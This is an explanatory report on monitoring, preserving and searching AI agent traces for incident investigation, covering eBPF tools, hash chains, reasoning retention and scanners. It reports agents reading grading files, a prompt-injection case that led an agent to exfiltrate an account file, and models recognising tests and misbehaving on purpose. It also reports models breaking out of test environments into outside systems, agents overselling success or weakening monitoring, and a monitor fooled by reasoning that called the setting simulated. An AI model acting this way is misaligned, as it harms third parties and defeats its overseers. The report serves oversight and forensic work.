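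In 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. In 16 of these (18.2%), two assessors found activity unrelated to the task. In six of the 16, all with the same DeepSeek model, the agent read the files that graded its work. Some of the other flags are debatable, such as one for a web search during the bibliography task, which is a sensible way to check whether a publication exists. The 18.2% figure doesn't measure how much the agent's log misses, because it comes from comparing the system record with the test results, not with the log. The log may well list a command that opened a grading file.

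Sometimes the program receives a different command from the one in the log. A command passes through several pieces of software, and each may reinterpret quotation marks, backslashes or line breaks. For example, `console.log("test")` can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable instead of the word "test". *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 47,828 shell calls from developers' ordinary work on Windows, and re-sent the risky ones along the same path to a harmless program that reported what it received.

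Among Claude Code's Bash calls that contained code, escape sequences or long text, 12.0% changed before they ran. Of the calls whose backslashes changed, 80.7% ran the wrong action without any error. On Linux, commands that the harness passed to the shell as an argument always arrived unchanged.

These changes can lead an investigator to blame the model for a fault in the software around it. Of 426 calls that failed with a Bash or Python parsing error, 306 were valid when the model wrote them. Each failure looked like an error in the agent's own text, both in what the agent received and to anyone who read only the trace. A record of the arguments the program received would show the difference.

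### eBPF

Linux's older ways of recording system calls include the audit system, which Bühler and colleagues used for part of their study. Many newer tools use eBPF, which lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel. These programs can discard irrelevant events before the machine takes time to copy them elsewhere.

The *eBPF Documentation* describes how this works. A developer writes a small program and chooses a hook, a point in the kernel or in an application where the program should run, such as the start of a system call. Before the kernel accepts the program, a verifier checks that it will always finish and won't access memory outside its bounds. The kernel then translates the program into machine instructions and runs it every time execution reaches the hook. The program stores its results in a shared structure, where ordinary software can read them.

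The eBPF verifier checks whether a program is safe to run, but it doesn't check the program's purpose. Loading an eBPF program normally requires administrator rights. An agent with the same rights could probably turn off the monitoring, so a company that relies on eBPF should run its agents under ordinary accounts.

OpenTelemetry also has a tool that uses eBPF to produce ordinary spans for calls to OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers, without changes to the application. It can't always recover details that exist only inside the application. To explain why a file was deleted, an investigator needs those model calls and the system calls linked in one record.

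### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that collects both and links them. The tool works from outside the agent, so companies can use it on agents whose code they can't change.

The agent and the model provider encrypt the messages they send each other, but inside the agent's process, a request is readable just before the encryption library encrypts it, and a response is readable just after the library decrypts it. AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to the library functions that encrypt and decrypt, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, and copies the text. Providers often stream a response in fragments, which AgentSight reassembles.

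Other eBPF programs record effects by logging when the agent's processes run programs, open files or connect to the network. AgentSight tracks these processes in a family tree, which includes every process the agent starts and any that those processes start. A filter in the kernel discards events from processes outside the tree, because the machine's other work would otherwise make the agent's events hard to find.

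AgentSight then uses three clues to link a model's response to an effect:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the action follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

Suppose the model's response contains the command `./cleanup.sh`, and 200 milliseconds later a process that the harness started runs a file with that name. All three clues (timing, file name and ancestry) link that process to the response. Ten seconds later the script opens the password file. This is too late for the time window, and the response never mentioned the password file, so only ancestry links its opening to the response, through the script's process.

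The paper calls the resulting links definitive, which is too strong. Two sub-agents can share one process, and if both ask for `config.json` within the same half second, every clue fits both. The paper gives no rule for choosing between them.

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on a staged attack. They asked an agent to download and build a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file listing user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which it passed to a second model. That model reported an attack with high confidence because the actions didn't fit the agent's stated goal.

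This shows that the tool can capture a whole attack, from the web page to the outgoing connection. The paper reports no comparable test on harmless runs, so it's unclear how often the second model would raise a false alarm. A model's summary of a trace can also be wrong, even when the 37 events it summarizes were recorded accurately.

Reading the traffic is harder with some agents than with others. According to the tool's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, Claude Code has its encryption library built into its main program, so AgentSight must find the right functions there. AgentSight can't read the traffic of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, through eBPF at all. It reads the session files that Cursor writes instead, so the investigator is again relying on the agent's own record.

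### Effects that come hours later

Suppose the storage agent writes a clean-up script and schedules it to run every night. The agent finishes and its process exits. At two in the morning, the machine's scheduler starts the script, which deletes the wrong files.

AgentSight would miss the deletion. The scheduler was running before the agent and doesn't descend from it, so the filter would discard the script's system calls. Even if AgentSight kept them, the time window would have closed hours earlier. The script's name might match something in an old response, but that alone would be weak evidence.

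Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, address this by attaching a label to whatever the agent touches. AgentLoupe reads model traffic in the same way as AgentSight. When it recognises a new prompt, it gives the part of the program that sent the prompt a numbered label, which then spreads by fixed rules. In the scheduled clean-up, label 7 would travel like this:

| Event | What happens to the label |
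|---|---|
| The agent sends a prompt | AgentLoupe gives it label 7 |
| The agent writes the script and the scheduler's entry | Both files get label 7 |
| The agent exits | The files keep the label |
| The scheduler opens the entry and starts the script | The scheduler gets label 7 and passes it to the script's process |
| The script connects to another machine | The connection gets label 7 |

An investigator who starts from the connection can look up label 7 and find the prompt. This works however long the delay, as long as the label survives.

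However, labels can spread too far. *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks across computer networks, calls this dependency explosion. A cautious tracker treats everything a long-running program has read as a possible cause of everything the program does afterwards. For example, under AgentLoupe's rules, the scheduler acquires label 7 when it opens the agent's entry, and could then pass the label to unrelated jobs.

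AgentLoupe limits how far labels spread by starting a new label with every independent prompt and recording a reference to the old one. It also blocks some transfers between sessions. But the scheduler never sends a prompt, so limiting the spread there would depend on optional settings that expire labels or exclude chosen sources.

Too many links can also cause errors in later analysis. *SherAgent* (2026) found that when a model investigates an attack, extra events can make it overlook important ones or follow the wrong branch. AgentLoupe passes its linked events to a model for a risk assessment, so it could have the same problem.

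Bao and colleagues present two case studies. In one, an agent scheduled a program that later gave an outside party control of the machine. AgentLoupe traced the outside party's connection back to the original request. In the other, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a file that coding agents read when they start. A later session read the file and ran an unwanted command in response to an ordinary request. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

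Both cases show that labels can connect events that AgentSight's clues would not. But the researchers knew the right answer in advance and have not measured how often AgentLoupe makes false links or misses real ones. They inferred from AgentSight's design that it would fail in these cases, and they leave a direct test for future work.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) also labels files but doesn't read prompts, so it can link an effect to an agent's run, though not to a single request. It reconstructed the same planned chain of events in all 30 runs of each test configuration. The researchers acknowledge that one of their rules creates false links, because a process gets a label when any process it started exits, even if it never used that process's output.

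They also warn that labels disappear if the machine restarts or runs short of memory. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in kernel memory too, so a restart would probably erase them unless they were saved elsewhere. A nightly job can remain scheduled after a restart, and the script would then run without a label.

### Leaving an uncertain link out

Wong and Chen's ExecWeave, mentioned in the previous section, is more cautious. When an agent declares a command, ExecWeave looks for a matching process until three seconds pass, the tool call finishes or the agent declares another command, whichever comes first. A process matches if it has the same program name or the same arguments. ExecWeave links a process to the tool call only if no other process matches, and it marks the link as inferred and not causal.

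Suppose the storage agent runs `python cleanup.py` while another agent on the machine runs `python report.py`. Both processes have the program name `python`, so both match the storage agent's command, and ExecWeave links the command to neither. This prevents a wrong guess, but a person could have identified the right process by reading the arguments.

Wong and Chen tested this rule with negative controls, artificial event records for which they knew the right answer. When several processes matched, ExecWeave made no link, while a version that always chose the process nearest in time made false links. When they removed the true process from the record and left one wrong process that also matched, ExecWeave linked the command to the wrong process.

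A simpler rule that compared only the program's location did just as well on these tests, so they provide no evidence that ExecWeave's more elaborate matching helps. The tests also don't show how often ExecWeave would omit a link in ordinary use.

ExecWeave's standard collector takes snapshots of the machine at intervals, so it misses any process that starts and finishes between two snapshots. It recorded a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 trials with snapshots every 20 milliseconds, but never with snapshots every 500 milliseconds. At the longer interval, it recorded even a process lasting about a quarter of a second in only 13 of 30 trials, and many everyday commands finish faster than that. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead follow each system call, but Wong and Chen's main measurements use the snapshots.

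In ExecWeave's one test with a real agent framework, three agents ran inside the same process. ExecWeave correctly linked each agent to that process, but if the process had deleted a file, the operating system could not have shown which agent was responsible.

### The cost in time

All three papers measured how much longer a task takes under observation:

| Tool | Task | Without the tool | With the tool | Added time |
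|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| AgentSight | Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| AgentSight | Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |
| AgentLoupe | Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s | 174.65 s | 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Writing code | 100.40 s | 108.40 s | 8.0% |
| AgentLoupe | Compiling source code | 23.00 s | 24.78 s | 7.7% |
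| ExecWeave | Short file and process test | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| ExecWeave | Medium file and process test | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| ExecWeave | Long file and process test | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

AgentSight's average overhead is 2.9%. Bao and colleagues got the same average when they ran AgentSight on their own three tasks, which is some independent support. AgentLoupe's average was 6.7%. Most of the difference comes from spreading the labels, because AgentLoupe's overhead was about the same as AgentSight's when that feature was turned off.

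The smaller percentages are uncertain because an agent rarely does a task the same way twice. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times per condition, and Bao and colleagues five times. When Bühler and colleagues timed their own monitoring over ten runs per condition, the median run was faster with monitoring in 8 of 12 comparisons. Monitoring can't speed up an agent, so they attribute this to variation between runs. The figures for AgentSight and AgentLoupe are evidence that the delay is small, but they are too imprecise to distinguish 2% from 5%.

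ExecWeave's overhead of 62.3% to 408.8% looks much worse, but its tests were very different. They involved reading and writing files and starting processes, with no waiting for a model, and the times include starting and stopping the collector. ExecWeave added between 0.4 and 2.6 seconds, which would hardly be noticeable when an agent spends two minutes waiting for its model. The slowdown might be much more noticeable for an agent that compiles large programs all day. None of the three papers compares all three tools on the same tasks.

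### A wrong link or no link?

A wrong link can end an investigation too early, as it would have with the two agents that shared an identity. If there is no link, somebody has to go through the records by hand, which takes time. If nobody does, the agent responsible can do the same thing again.

Which error is worse depends on what the company will do with the link. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed link is right, *W* the cost of acting on a wrong one, and *U* the cost of leaving the matter unknown. Acting on the link has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*, so it is worthwhile when

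*p* > 1 − *U*/*W*.

If blaming the wrong agent would waste 40 hours of work and a manual search would take 4, the company should act on a link only if it is more than 90% sure of it. If instead an attacker may still be active, and leaving the link unknown would do as much harm as wasting 30 hours, being more than 25% sure is enough. A security team looking for leads can therefore accept many of AgentLoupe's extra links, while a manager deciding whose access to remove needs a more cautious method, closer to ExecWeave.

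Neither tool provides a value for *p*. AgentLoupe's error rates are unknown. ExecWeave gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95, but Wong and Chen say this score is not a probability. To estimate *p*, researchers could give each command a unique marker that its processes inherit, hide the markers from the tools, and count how many links each tool gets wrong or misses.

In everyday use, a harness could leave such markers visible, and the investigator could match a process to its tool call by reading the marker, much as a `trace-id` connects two services. Wong and Chen also suggest replacing guesswork with identifiers that software passes along, although agents, tools and the programs between them would all have to support this.

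When a tool has to guess, it could also show the investigator every candidate and the evidence for each. ExecWeave counts the cases it leaves unresolved but doesn't add every rejected candidate to its graph, so the investigator may have to search the original events again.

### Remote machines and reasons

All three tools record only what happens on the machine they run on. When the storage agent deleted the orders backup, its machine only sent a request to the cloud provider, whose computers carried out the deletion. The clean-up script could have sent all four hundred deletions over a single connection. The local system calls would then show only one connection and some traffic, and the investigator would need the cloud audit log to count the deletions. Similarly, when an agent calls a tool server on another company's machine, the local record shows the call but not what the server did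 in response.

The tools also can't observe the agent's reasons. The prompts and responses they intercept, which Zheng and colleagues call the agent's "intent", are only the messages exchanged between the agent and the model. When a provider returns encrypted reasoning, as OpenAI does with Codex, the reasoning stays unreadable even after the network encryption is removed. Reasoning that is readable is still the model's own account of why it acted.

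The system calls themselves are no easier to interpret. Opening a file of passwords produces the same system call whether the agent is trying to steal them or to check that the file has the right permissions. When the assessors in the study by Bühler and colleagues couldn't tell what an agent had been trying to do, they went back to the agent's own log.

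## What must be kept and protected for a trace to serve as evidence?

An investigator using the agent's own log may want to rerun the decision, and may later have to persuade an insurer or a court that nobody has altered the log. While the agent is still running, the company has to save most of what the investigator will need for both tasks.

### What a rerun needs

To rerun the deletion, engineers send the model exactly what it received at 14:03:17, just after the listing came back, and let it choose again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the bare minimum as the message history and snapshots of the file system. A fuller list for the storage agent would be:

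| What to keep | Why the rerun needs it |
|---|---|
| Every message, as the model received it | The ticket's wording may have affected the choice |
| Standing instructions and tool definitions | The model chooses among the tools described to it |
| Exact model version and settings | A general model name may now lead to a newer model |
| Complete tool results | Nobody can produce the same listing again, because the backup is gone |
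| A snapshot of files and storage details from before the action | The agent may look at something it didn't look at the first time |
| Encrypted reasoning blocks | The model uses its earlier reasoning when it continues |

Some settings are part of the input. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to how Claude models reason before answering, explains that the API (the interface programs use to call the model) writes the reasoning settings and the effort level into the prompt. A rerun at a different effort level therefore gives the model a different prompt.

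Identical input can lead to different choices, so engineers have to rerun the deletion many times. They can make some models more repeatable by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Anthropic's recent models accept only the default value, and from the API version of 21 October 2026, any request that sets the temperature returns an error on every Claude model.

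Investigators often want to change something before a rerun, such as the wording of the ticket. Anthropic's newest models make this harder. They return their reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the harness must send back unchanged with each tool result. If someone has altered the instructions, the tools or an earlier message, every block after the change fails a check, and the API may reject the request. In the storage run, engineers could still remove the "temp" tag from the listing, because the listing was the last thing the model read before it decided. But the model reasoned again after reading the ticket, so editing the ticket would make those later blocks fail the check. The simplest solution is to discard everything after the ticket and let the agent continue from there, but the agent may then never face the same decision.

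The reasoning blocks of four Claude models, including Fable 5.2, work only in the account that produced them or in one linked to it. If an outside investigator reruns the agent from any other account, the API drops the blocks without an error. The rerun would continue without the model's earlier reasoning, and the investigator might not notice.

### When outside services have changed

Engineers can't safely connect a rerun to the live storage. The backup is no longer there, other objects have been added and removed, and the agent might delete something else. Engineers usually replay the stored tool results instead, so when the agent requests the listing, the harness returns the one from 14:03.

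This works until the agent makes a request that the original run never made, because there is no stored reply to return. For example, in one rerun the agent might ask when anybody last opened the backup. If the snapshot includes access times, the harness can answer from it. Otherwise, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that a language model could simulate the tool's reply.

A simulated reply can determine what the agent does. If the simulated reply is "yesterday", the agent will probably keep the backup, and if it is "never", the agent will probably delete it. Engineers would then be measuring the effect of an invented reply as much as the agent's judgement. They should at least count runs that used only recorded replies separately from runs that needed simulated ones.

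The agent may also notice that the setting is artificial. The essay warns that this can distort tests, and its examples show that the distortion doesn't always make a model look better. Some Gemini models recognised that they were being tested for a particular bad action and deliberately took it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated test settings as puzzles or as simulations without consequences. If the storage agent deletes the backup in an unconvincing copy of the company's systems, it may do so for a reason that didn't apply during the original run.

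### Sampling and truncation

A company that keeps a random 10% of its traces has a one-in-ten chance of having the trace it needs. If the investigation also needs the trace of the script that added the "temp" tag, and the company samples each run independently, the chance of having both is one in a hundred. If the company instead decides which traces to keep after each run ends, it can keep the trace of every run that deleted something. That rule would not save the trace of the tagging run, which deleted nothing and would have looked harmless for weeks.

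Truncation can remove the one line that matters. The listing in the storage example was about 36,000 tokens long. If the tracing database truncates long values and the listing is alphabetical, the stored part might end before `orders-backup`. The trace would then appear to contain the whole listing, but the tag would be missing. Clearly marking the cut would prevent that misunderstanding, and storing the full text separately would preserve the evidence.

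### Context compaction

Context compaction replaces older parts of a conversation with a shorter version, as Codex does when its prompt gets too long. This changes the information the model has when it acts, so compaction affects the agent as well as the log.

Suppose the storage agent had been working for hours, and the ticket also told it to ask before deleting anything larger than a terabyte. A summary of the conversation made at noon keeps the permission to delete "temp" objects but omits this condition. At 14:05 the agent deletes a three-terabyte backup. An investigator who has only the shortened conversation will conclude that nobody set a condition, while one who has only the ticket will conclude that the agent ignored it. To discover that the summary dropped the condition, the investigator needs the original messages, the summary and a record of when the summary replaced them.

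The providers' own compaction tools make this difficult in different ways:

- **Anthropic:** Anthropic's *Compaction* describes how the API writes a summary once the input passes a set length, and drops all earlier messages from later requests.
- **OpenAI:** The API returns an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Developers may then drop everything before it. If a developer added a tool during the run, automatic compaction puts the tool's definition inside the encrypted item too.

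*Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes an earlier description of the method, in which user messages stayed word for word and a single encrypted item replaced the model's messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning. The storage agent read the ticket through a tool, so the ticket's text would have been replaced too. An investigator couldn't read the item to check whether the condition survived, although engineers could send it back to the model and see how the model behaves.

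Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lists a third option, in which developers write their own summarizer. This takes more work, but they can then log the summary and the instructions that produced it.

A log can also contain information that the model didn't have. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears the oldest tool results from a long conversation and replaces them with placeholder text. The API does the clearing, so the application's copy may still include results that were no longer available to the model. A rerun from that copy would then give the model information it lacked in the original run. Companies that use such features should log each clearing as an event in the run.

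### What reasoning text can a customer keep?

For most commercial models, the customer gets a summary at best.

| Model | Readable reasoning | Encrypted reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 and later, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | None by default, a summary on request | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier Claude 4 models | A summary by default when reasoning is on | Yes |
| OpenAI's commercial reasoning models | None by default, a summary on request if the model supports it | On request |
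| OpenAI's gpt-oss models | Full text | Not needed |

The Claude rows come from Anthropic's guide as of November 2026, which states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy as of June 2026, and some customers must verify their organisation before they can get summaries. The gpt-oss models are different because anyone can download and run them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show the full text to end users, but notes that it may help researchers.

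According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to customers, but the Claude 4 models return a summary instead.

The defaults can surprise people who assume their logs are complete. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening his own session logs to read the model's reasoning and finding no text, only a 600-character signature, which is the encrypted copy of the reasoning.

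Anthropic explains that a different model writes the summaries, so they need careful reading. In the storage trace, the model wrote 5,400 tokens before the deletion. If the log has only a 150-word summary, most of the reasoning is missing, and the second model determined what was left out. Some Claude models also write short progress notes for the person watching the agent. When summaries are on, these notes look the same as summaries of reasoning, so an investigator could mistake a status message for the model's reasoning.

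Developers might try to get around the limits by asking the model to write out its reasoning in its answer, but several recent Claude models may refuse.

Encrypted blocks are worth keeping even though the customer can't read them. A faithful rerun requires them, and Anthropic's servers already decrypt them to continue a conversation, so the company could in principle decrypt them for an investigation too. Even the full text might not reliably explain an action.

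### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log that anyone can edit is weak evidence, particularly if the people who run the agent could be blamed for what it did. A hash chain makes later changes detectable. It uses a hash function, *H*, which turns text of any length into a short value. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different value. The hash of each log entry, *e*ᵢ, also covers the hash before it:

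*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Suppose the colleague whose script tagged the backup later removes the word "temp" from the stored listing. The hashes below are made up and much shorter than real ones.

| Log entry | Original hash | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads the ticket | `3f9a` | `3f9a` |
| 2. Agent lists storage; backup tagged "temp" | `b27c` | `5d10` |
| 3. Agent deletes the backup | `81e4` | `c6f2` |

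If the colleague edits only the text, the second entry no longer matches its stored hash, `b27c`. If he also recalculates the later hashes, the log becomes consistent again, but it now ends in `c6f2`. The company can detect this only if it saved `81e4` somewhere he couldn't change it, such as an account run by another team. If the company saves the latest hash only on the hour, anyone with access has 55 minutes to rewrite the record of the 14:05 deletion without leaving a mismatch.

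A hash chain can't show that the log was true or complete when the program wrote it. When the clean-up script returned "done" after deleting four hundred objects, a chain would have preserved "done". If the harness crashed before it recorded a step, the chain would continue from the next entry. An attacker who controlled the harness could write false entries, and the chain would protect those too. To check for missing steps, an investigator has to compare the log with a record that someone else controls, such as the cloud audit log.

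Attestation adds cryptographic proof of which software or machine produced a record. This can help expose entries from an impostor, but genuine software can still record something false.

Wang and colleagues found "little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces" in the 71 works they surveyed, but this doesn't show that such protection is rare in practice. They chose the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, and they caution that a system's absence from their tables is not evidence that it doesn't exist. Most of the works are research papers, which may not mention log protection because it has little to do with their results. Anyone who wants to use a trace from one of these systems in a dispute will still have to ask how its operator protected it.

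### Personal data and secrets

A trace with enough text for a rerun also contains any personal data and passwords that the agent read. Companies can reduce the risk of exposing this information by removing sensitive text or deleting traces early, but either can make a rerun impossible.

The harness can usually replace a password with a dummy value before it writes the log, because a rerun with recorded replies never contacts the real service. Personal details are harder to remove because they may have affected the decision. If an agent rejected a job applicant and the company has replaced the applicant's name and address in the log with "PERSON_1", nobody can test whether the name made a difference.

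Editing a stored conversation can also break it. Under Anthropic's check on earlier messages, removing a customer's name from the start of a conversation invalidates the reasoning blocks that follow. Encrypted blocks may also contain personal details that the company can't find or remove. One answer is to keep an edited copy for everyday use and a sealed original that only a few people can open after an incident.

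Deletion conflicts with hash chains because removing an entry breaks the chain. Engineers can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. They can then delete the text and still verify the remaining entries. A short value such as a phone number needs extra protection, because someone could hash every possible number and look for a match. Engineers can prevent this by adding a random value to the text before hashing it, then deleting both together.

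How long to keep traces depends partly on how long harm takes to be noticed. The faulty tag was weeks old when the agent read it, so a company that deletes everything after 14 days would have lost the trace of the tagging run before the backup disappeared. It could instead keep the spans for a year and the message text for a few weeks, and suspend deletion as soon as somebody reports an incident. The text would still be gone if nobody noticed the error for months.

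### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets minimum logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. A storage maintenance agent would probably fall outside this class. Three articles matter here:

- **Article 12** requires that high-risk systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. The text in the European Commission's *Article 12* gives three purposes: identifying situations where the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, helping the provider monitor it after sale, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation.
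- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs that they control for at least six months, according to the wording in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*.
- **Article 26** puts the same six-month minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system, for logs under their control, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out.

Article 12 is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Logs of its use must include when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

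None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the wording of the three articles alone but postponed them:

| High-risk system | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, and their safety components | From 2 August 2028 |
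| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed |

The amendments also let the Commission limit some duties for products where other EU safety laws give equivalent protection. This power covers Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26, so a provider could be excused from keeping logs while its customers still had to keep theirs.

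Data protection law still applies, and both retention articles allow it to override the six-month minimum, so a company can't use the AI Act alone to justify storing every conversation.

The three articles require much less information than a rerun does. They don't mention message text, tool results, reasoning or hash chains. A recruitment agent's log might show that the agent rejected an applicant at 10:14, which version of the model it used, and which supervisor reviewed the decision. That could arguably satisfy Article 12, but nobody could rerun the decision without the application and the instructions the model read.

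## How are very large collections of traces searched and summarised?

After losing the orders backup, the company will want to know whether its agents have deleted anything else they should have kept. Nobody can read a million traces, but a random sample may be enough if the behaviour is common enough. If it occurs in 1% of runs, a sample of 300 traces has a 95% chance of including at least one case. If only ten runs in the million wrongly deleted something, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance would require reading about 259,000 traces. Reviewers can use a sample to estimate how common a behaviour is or how two groups of runs differ, but to find rare events they need to search the whole collection.

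### Scanners

A scanner is any automated method of finding a pattern in logs, such as a simple text search or a language model that reads each trace and answers a question about it. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, demonstrate both with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool. They had 1,247 transcripts of four models attempting hacking exercises, and the scores were lower than they expected. They read some of the transcripts and found agents declining to take key steps, often because the steps were "too dangerous".

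A keyword search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", meant to show how often the models refused, found a few refusals but missed others because the models' wording varied, especially across generations. A count based on those keywords would have been too low, and could have made one model look more willing than another merely because it refused in different words.

A scanner in Inspect Scout returns a value for each transcript or message, such as yes, no or a number. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, users can check a scanner against examples that people have labelled. The UK AI Security Institute recommends checking a subset of the results after a scanner's first run. It should include transcripts the scanner did not flag, since checking only flagged transcripts would reveal false alarms but not missed cases. For very rare events, even a large unflagged subset will probably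 contain no real cases, so engineers may have to add some known cases to find out how many the scanner misses.

A scanner also needs a threshold for what counts as a detection. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has several models look for cheating in each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. In one set of results, it counted a detection when the average rating was at least 5. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more cheating.

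### Ten cases in a million traces

Suppose ten of the company's million traces contain a wrongful deletion, and a filter catches 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1% of harmless traces. The filter will flag nine of the ten, along with about 10,000 harmless traces. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flagged trace, reviewing them all will take about 834 hours, or five months of full-time work for one person. On average, the reviewer will read more than 1,100 traces for every real case found.

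The share of flagged traces that are real is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*),

where *p* is the share of all traces that are real cases, *s* is the share of real cases that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless traces that it wrongly flags. When *p* is tiny, *f* largely determines the reviewer's workload. A perfect catch rate would add just one real case to the pile, while cutting *f* to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms.

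The company could instead have a language model read the flagged traces before a person does. If the model has the same error rates as the filter, the numbers become:

| Stage | Traces to read | Real cases among them | Real cases missed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | 1,000,000 | 10 | 0 |
| After the filter | about 10,009 | 9 | 1 |
| After the model's review | about 108 | about 8 | about 2 |

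A person can read 108 traces in nine hours. But the calculation assumes the model's mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. If the same harmless feature causes both to raise false alarms, many more of those false alarms will reach the reviewer.

Long runs of false alarms may also make reviewers careless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

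### Anthropic's search for intrusions

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered another company's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the tests had finished.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first search, which covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. By the time of its report, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions. A random 10% sample of the runs would have had slightly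 less than an even chance of including any of the six.

This first search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to do the searching because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. It discovered the overlooked transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. One of them recorded a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January.

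Companies can guard against such gaps by using a separate source, such as billing records, to list every run and then checking that list against the transcripts they searched. A more accurate scanner would not help if it never received the relevant transcripts.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including non-cyber evaluations, training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. If Claude had wrongly flagged even 0.1% of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had 9,200 false alarms to check.

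The search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But a search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and one that finds 80% would do so 41% of the time. The four also had a lot in common, since they all occurred in hacking exercises built by the same outside company. They were not a blind test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it ran the wider search. The first scan could also miss an agent that got out through an internal server, since its transcript might contain no public address.

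Transcripts can also mislead the model that reviews them. Anthropic tested a separate monitor, designed to find sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour after the event, on the incident involving Claude Mythos 5. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included its reasoning, in which it repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

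Removing the reasoning everywhere would make the monitor miss other problems. It probably caught the incident involving an internal research model only because the model noticed and described the harm it had caused. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything either version flags, but this would roughly double the cost and add false alarms.

### Estimating how common a behaviour is

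Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* estimates how often coding agents mislead their users or weaken the checks on their work. Transluce, a research organisation, used language models to judge about 8,600 real transcripts from two sources:

| Severe behaviour | Public SWE-chat dataset | Transluce's own agents |
|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
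| Weakening monitoring or review without permission | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

These are the rates at which the judges flagged transcripts, which can differ from the true rates if the judges make mistakes. If *r* is the flagged rate, the true rate is (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). With the filter's error rates from the earlier example, a flagged rate of 1.9% would mean a true rate of about 1.0%. The judges flagged almost nothing in Transluce's own transcripts, so they evidently raise few false alarms there. They could raise more on the public transcripts, which come from different users and projects. Those differences also make it hard to say why the two rates are so far apart.

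Researchers often read a larger share of the traces they expect to be interesting. Dubois and colleagues recommend this for rare but important categories. The results then have to be weighted by each group's share of the collection. Suppose 50,000 of the company's million runs deleted something, and engineers grade 1,000 of those and 1,000 of the rest. They find careless behaviour in 20 of the first group and one of the second, which is 1.05% of the traces they read. But deletion runs make up only 5% of the collection, so the weighted estimate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%. Almost half of this estimate depends on one trace, so the engineers should read more of the second group before relying on it.

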